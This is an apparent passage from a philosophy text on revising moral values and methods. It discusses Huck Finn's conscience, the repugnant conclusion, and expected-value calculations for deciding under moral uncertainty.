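In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is helping his friend Jim run away from Miss Watson, who owns him. As their raft nears the place where Jim would be free, Huck's conscience begins to trouble him. He thinks that Miss Watson never did him any harm and that he is helping to take her property. He is horrified when Jim says he will steal his own children out of slavery if he can't buy them. Huck decides to turn Jim in and at once feels light and happy. But as he paddles off to do it, Jim calls him his only friend, and Huck feels sick. When two men hunting for runaways ask about the man on his raft, Huck tells them the man is white.

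Bennett emphasises that all of Huck's reasons favour turning Jim in. Against them Huck has only a feeling, and he thinks he was weak and wicked to give way to it. He never concludes that slavery is wrong. He reasons that he would have felt just as bad if he had betrayed Jim, so there is no use in learning to do right, and he decides to do whatever comes handiest from then on. Huck gives up morality altogether, although a much smaller change would have solved his problem.

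In *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, Clarke (2020) argues that a careful reading of the whole novel does not support the lessons that Bennett and Nomy Arpaly draw from it. But the episode is a useful case even if Bennett has misread Twain's intentions.

Huck could have made a smaller change by giving up the belief that one person can own another. His conflict recurs with Jim's wife and children, but his rules about honesty and gratitude do not seem to cause the same trouble when slavery is not involved. This suggests that the fault lies in one of his values. His sickness at the thought of betraying Jim could then be rebutting evidence against that value. However, Huck's method is to apply the rules he has learned and treat his sympathies as temptations, so he does not count the sickness as evidence. He would have to change his method a little before he could use the sickness to correct the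 value.

Huck should not change his method of moral reasoning too much. Bennett describes a sick child who clings to his mother and screams when she tries to hand him to the doctor. If she simply followed her sympathy, she would keep the doctor away, which might well be wrong. So a rule of always following sympathy does badly on a case that few would dispute. A weaker rule, that strong sympathy is a reason to re-examine a principle, does better. If the mother re-examines the principle that sick children should see doctors, she will find good reasons for it. If Huck re-examined the principle about runaway slaves, he would find that he had learned it from a community that kept slaves, which is a reason to trust the principle less.

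If Huck asked how much else he would have to give up, the answer would mislead him, because everyone around him accepts slavery. Self-interest can't guide him either, because he expects to feel equally bad whatever he does. But he half recognises the importance of being able to undo a mistake. Before he sets off, he tells his conscience that "it ain't too late, yet", because he can still paddle ashore and report Jim. He can break his silence later as long as they are on the river, but if he speaks and Jim goes back to slavery, Huck may never be able to free him.

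### The repugnant conclusion

The "repugnant conclusion", named by Derek Parfit in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is the claim that for any large population with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Many people find this very hard to believe, but it follows from premises that seem unobjectionable. Michael Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) gives a simple version of the argument, in which any life with a welfare level above 0 is worth living.

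| World | People and welfare levels | Total welfare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| A+ | The same people at 101, and 99 million more at 1 | 200 million | 2 |
| Z | The same 100 million people as in A+, all at 3 | 300 million | 3 |

A+ seems better than A, because everyone in A is better off in A+ and the extra people have lives worth living. Z seems better than A+, because it has more total welfare, a higher average and perfect equality. If "better than" is transitive, Z must be better than A.

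One response is to reject a premise. MacAskill and colleagues mention critical-level views, on which it is bad to create people whose lives are not happy enough, even if those lives are worth living. Such a view can block the step from A to A+. Others deny that "better than" is transitive. Huemer instead accepts the conclusion and argues that the intuition against it is unreliable, partly because people cannot grasp very large numbers.

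There is evidence that this difficulty recurs elsewhere. William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to save birds from dying in oil ponds. On average, they offered about $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. If Z seems worse because of the size of its population, these results undercut that intuition.

Ana can check that by shrinking the example. If she divides every population by 100,000, A contains ten people and Z contains a thousand, about the size of a large school. If Z still seems worse, her trouble with vast numbers doesn't explain why. She may still be misjudging what a life at level 3 is like, by picturing a miserable life instead of a slightly good one. That would be a different fault in her method and would need a different check.

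Giving up transitivity would be the most disruptive change, because people rely on it whenever they compare three options. Rejecting the first step is less disruptive, but someone who rejects it using a critical-level view has to say that A+ is worse than A, even though none of the original people are worse off and all the new ones have lives worth living. Undisputed cases are hard to find in this area. Self-interest may also distort the debate, since everyone taking part already exists and may picture themselves among the lucky million. A decision about creating a vast population would be hard to undo, but few people ever face one, so most of us can leave the question open.

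In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2021), twenty-nine philosophers and economists took a position only on method. They agreed that a theory of population ethics can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion, though they did not all accept the conclusion itself. Many philosophers had rejected any theory that conflicted with the intuition against the conclusion, but the signatories treated that intuition as at most one consideration among others.

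### Acting before the diagnosis is settled

Ana may have to act before she knows whether her values or her methods are at fault. She can look for an option that is acceptable either way. For example, she could give the money now and ask her niece whether they can go to the theatre in a few months. She has then kept most of her promise if distance matters, and saved the child if it does not. She can also hedge in her thinking by writing down the reactions she has stopped trusting, so that she can return to them later.

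The cautious option is not always obvious. Someone who is unsure whether animals matter can avoid the risk of wronging them by being vegetarian, but any extra money she spends on that diet could have helped the poor. MacAskill and colleagues calculate that if a strict vegetarian diet cost $1.53 a week more than the cheapest diet, the difference over forty years would equal the roughly $3,200 that it then cost to save a life in a poor country. If she is also unsure about her duties to the poor, she risks doing wrong with either diet and has to estimate how likely and how serious each possible wrong is.

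She can also look for information that would help her decide between the diagnoses. MacAskill and colleagues call anything that should change a person's confidence in a fundamental moral claim "moral information", including arguments and experiences. They measure its value by how much it would improve the expected choiceworthiness of her decision. Information that could not change what she does has no value by this measure, though it might still bring her peace of mind.

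Suppose Ana has judged many pairs of cases, and every judgement favours distance. In the earlier model that allowed for bias, her credence that distance matters ends up at about 0.8. This is because she has a credence of 0.6 that she is reliable, in which case distance almost certainly matters, and a credence of 0.4 that she is biased, in which case the chance that it matters is still 0.5.

On the earlier scoring, wrongly keeping the promise scores −100 and wrongly giving scores −5. If she decides now, keeping the promise has an expected score of −20 and giving has an expected score of −4, so she should give.

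Now suppose Ana could first find out for certain whether she is biased. If she learned that she was reliable, she would keep her promise and score 0. If she learned that she was biased, she would give, with an expected score of 0.5 × −5 = −2.5. Her expected score before finding out is therefore 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × −2.5 = −1. This is 3 better than the −4 she would expect without the information, so the information is worth 3 points, where breaking the promise loses 5 points. Another judgement about a pair of cases would now be worth nothing, because she would be equally likely to favour distance again whether she was reliable or biased.

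A realistic check would be less than certain. Suppose Ana rewrites her cases to make the victims equally vivid, and this exercise correctly identifies her as reliable or biased 90 per cent of the time. If the result is "reliable", her credence that distance matters rises to

(0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.56 ÷ 0.58, or about 0.97.

The 0.2 is her credence that she is biased and distance matters anyway. She should keep her promise if her credence that distance matters is above about 0.95, so this result would change her decision. The exercise is worth 0.8. If the exercise were right only 80 per cent of the time, the same result would raise her credence to 0.93, which is below that threshold. She would then give the money whatever the result, so the exercise would be worthless for this decision.

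The reliability of the source matters just as much with larger sums. MacAskill and colleagues imagine the head of a foundation who has $10 million to spend on either malaria prevention or better conditions for hens. She is 99 per cent sure that the hens' conditions do not matter, but if they do, the grant for hens would do 38 times as much good as the other. They calculate that she should pay up to $3.7 million to learn the truth for certain. If the majority view among philosophers is right about moral issues 90 per cent of the time, she should pay up to about $2.3 million to learn what it is. By the same calculation, learning it would be worth only about $300,000 if it were right 75 per cent of the time, and nothing below about 73 per cent. So she has reason to find out how reliable philosophers' methods are before she pays, and the experiments on order and wording are relevant to that question.

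Ana also has to consider the harm that delay could do. Suppose the child might die while she investigates, and that this would be as bad as refusing to help. If the chance of the child dying in that time is more than about 16 per cent, she should give the money now, even if by waiting she would learn for certain whether she is biased.
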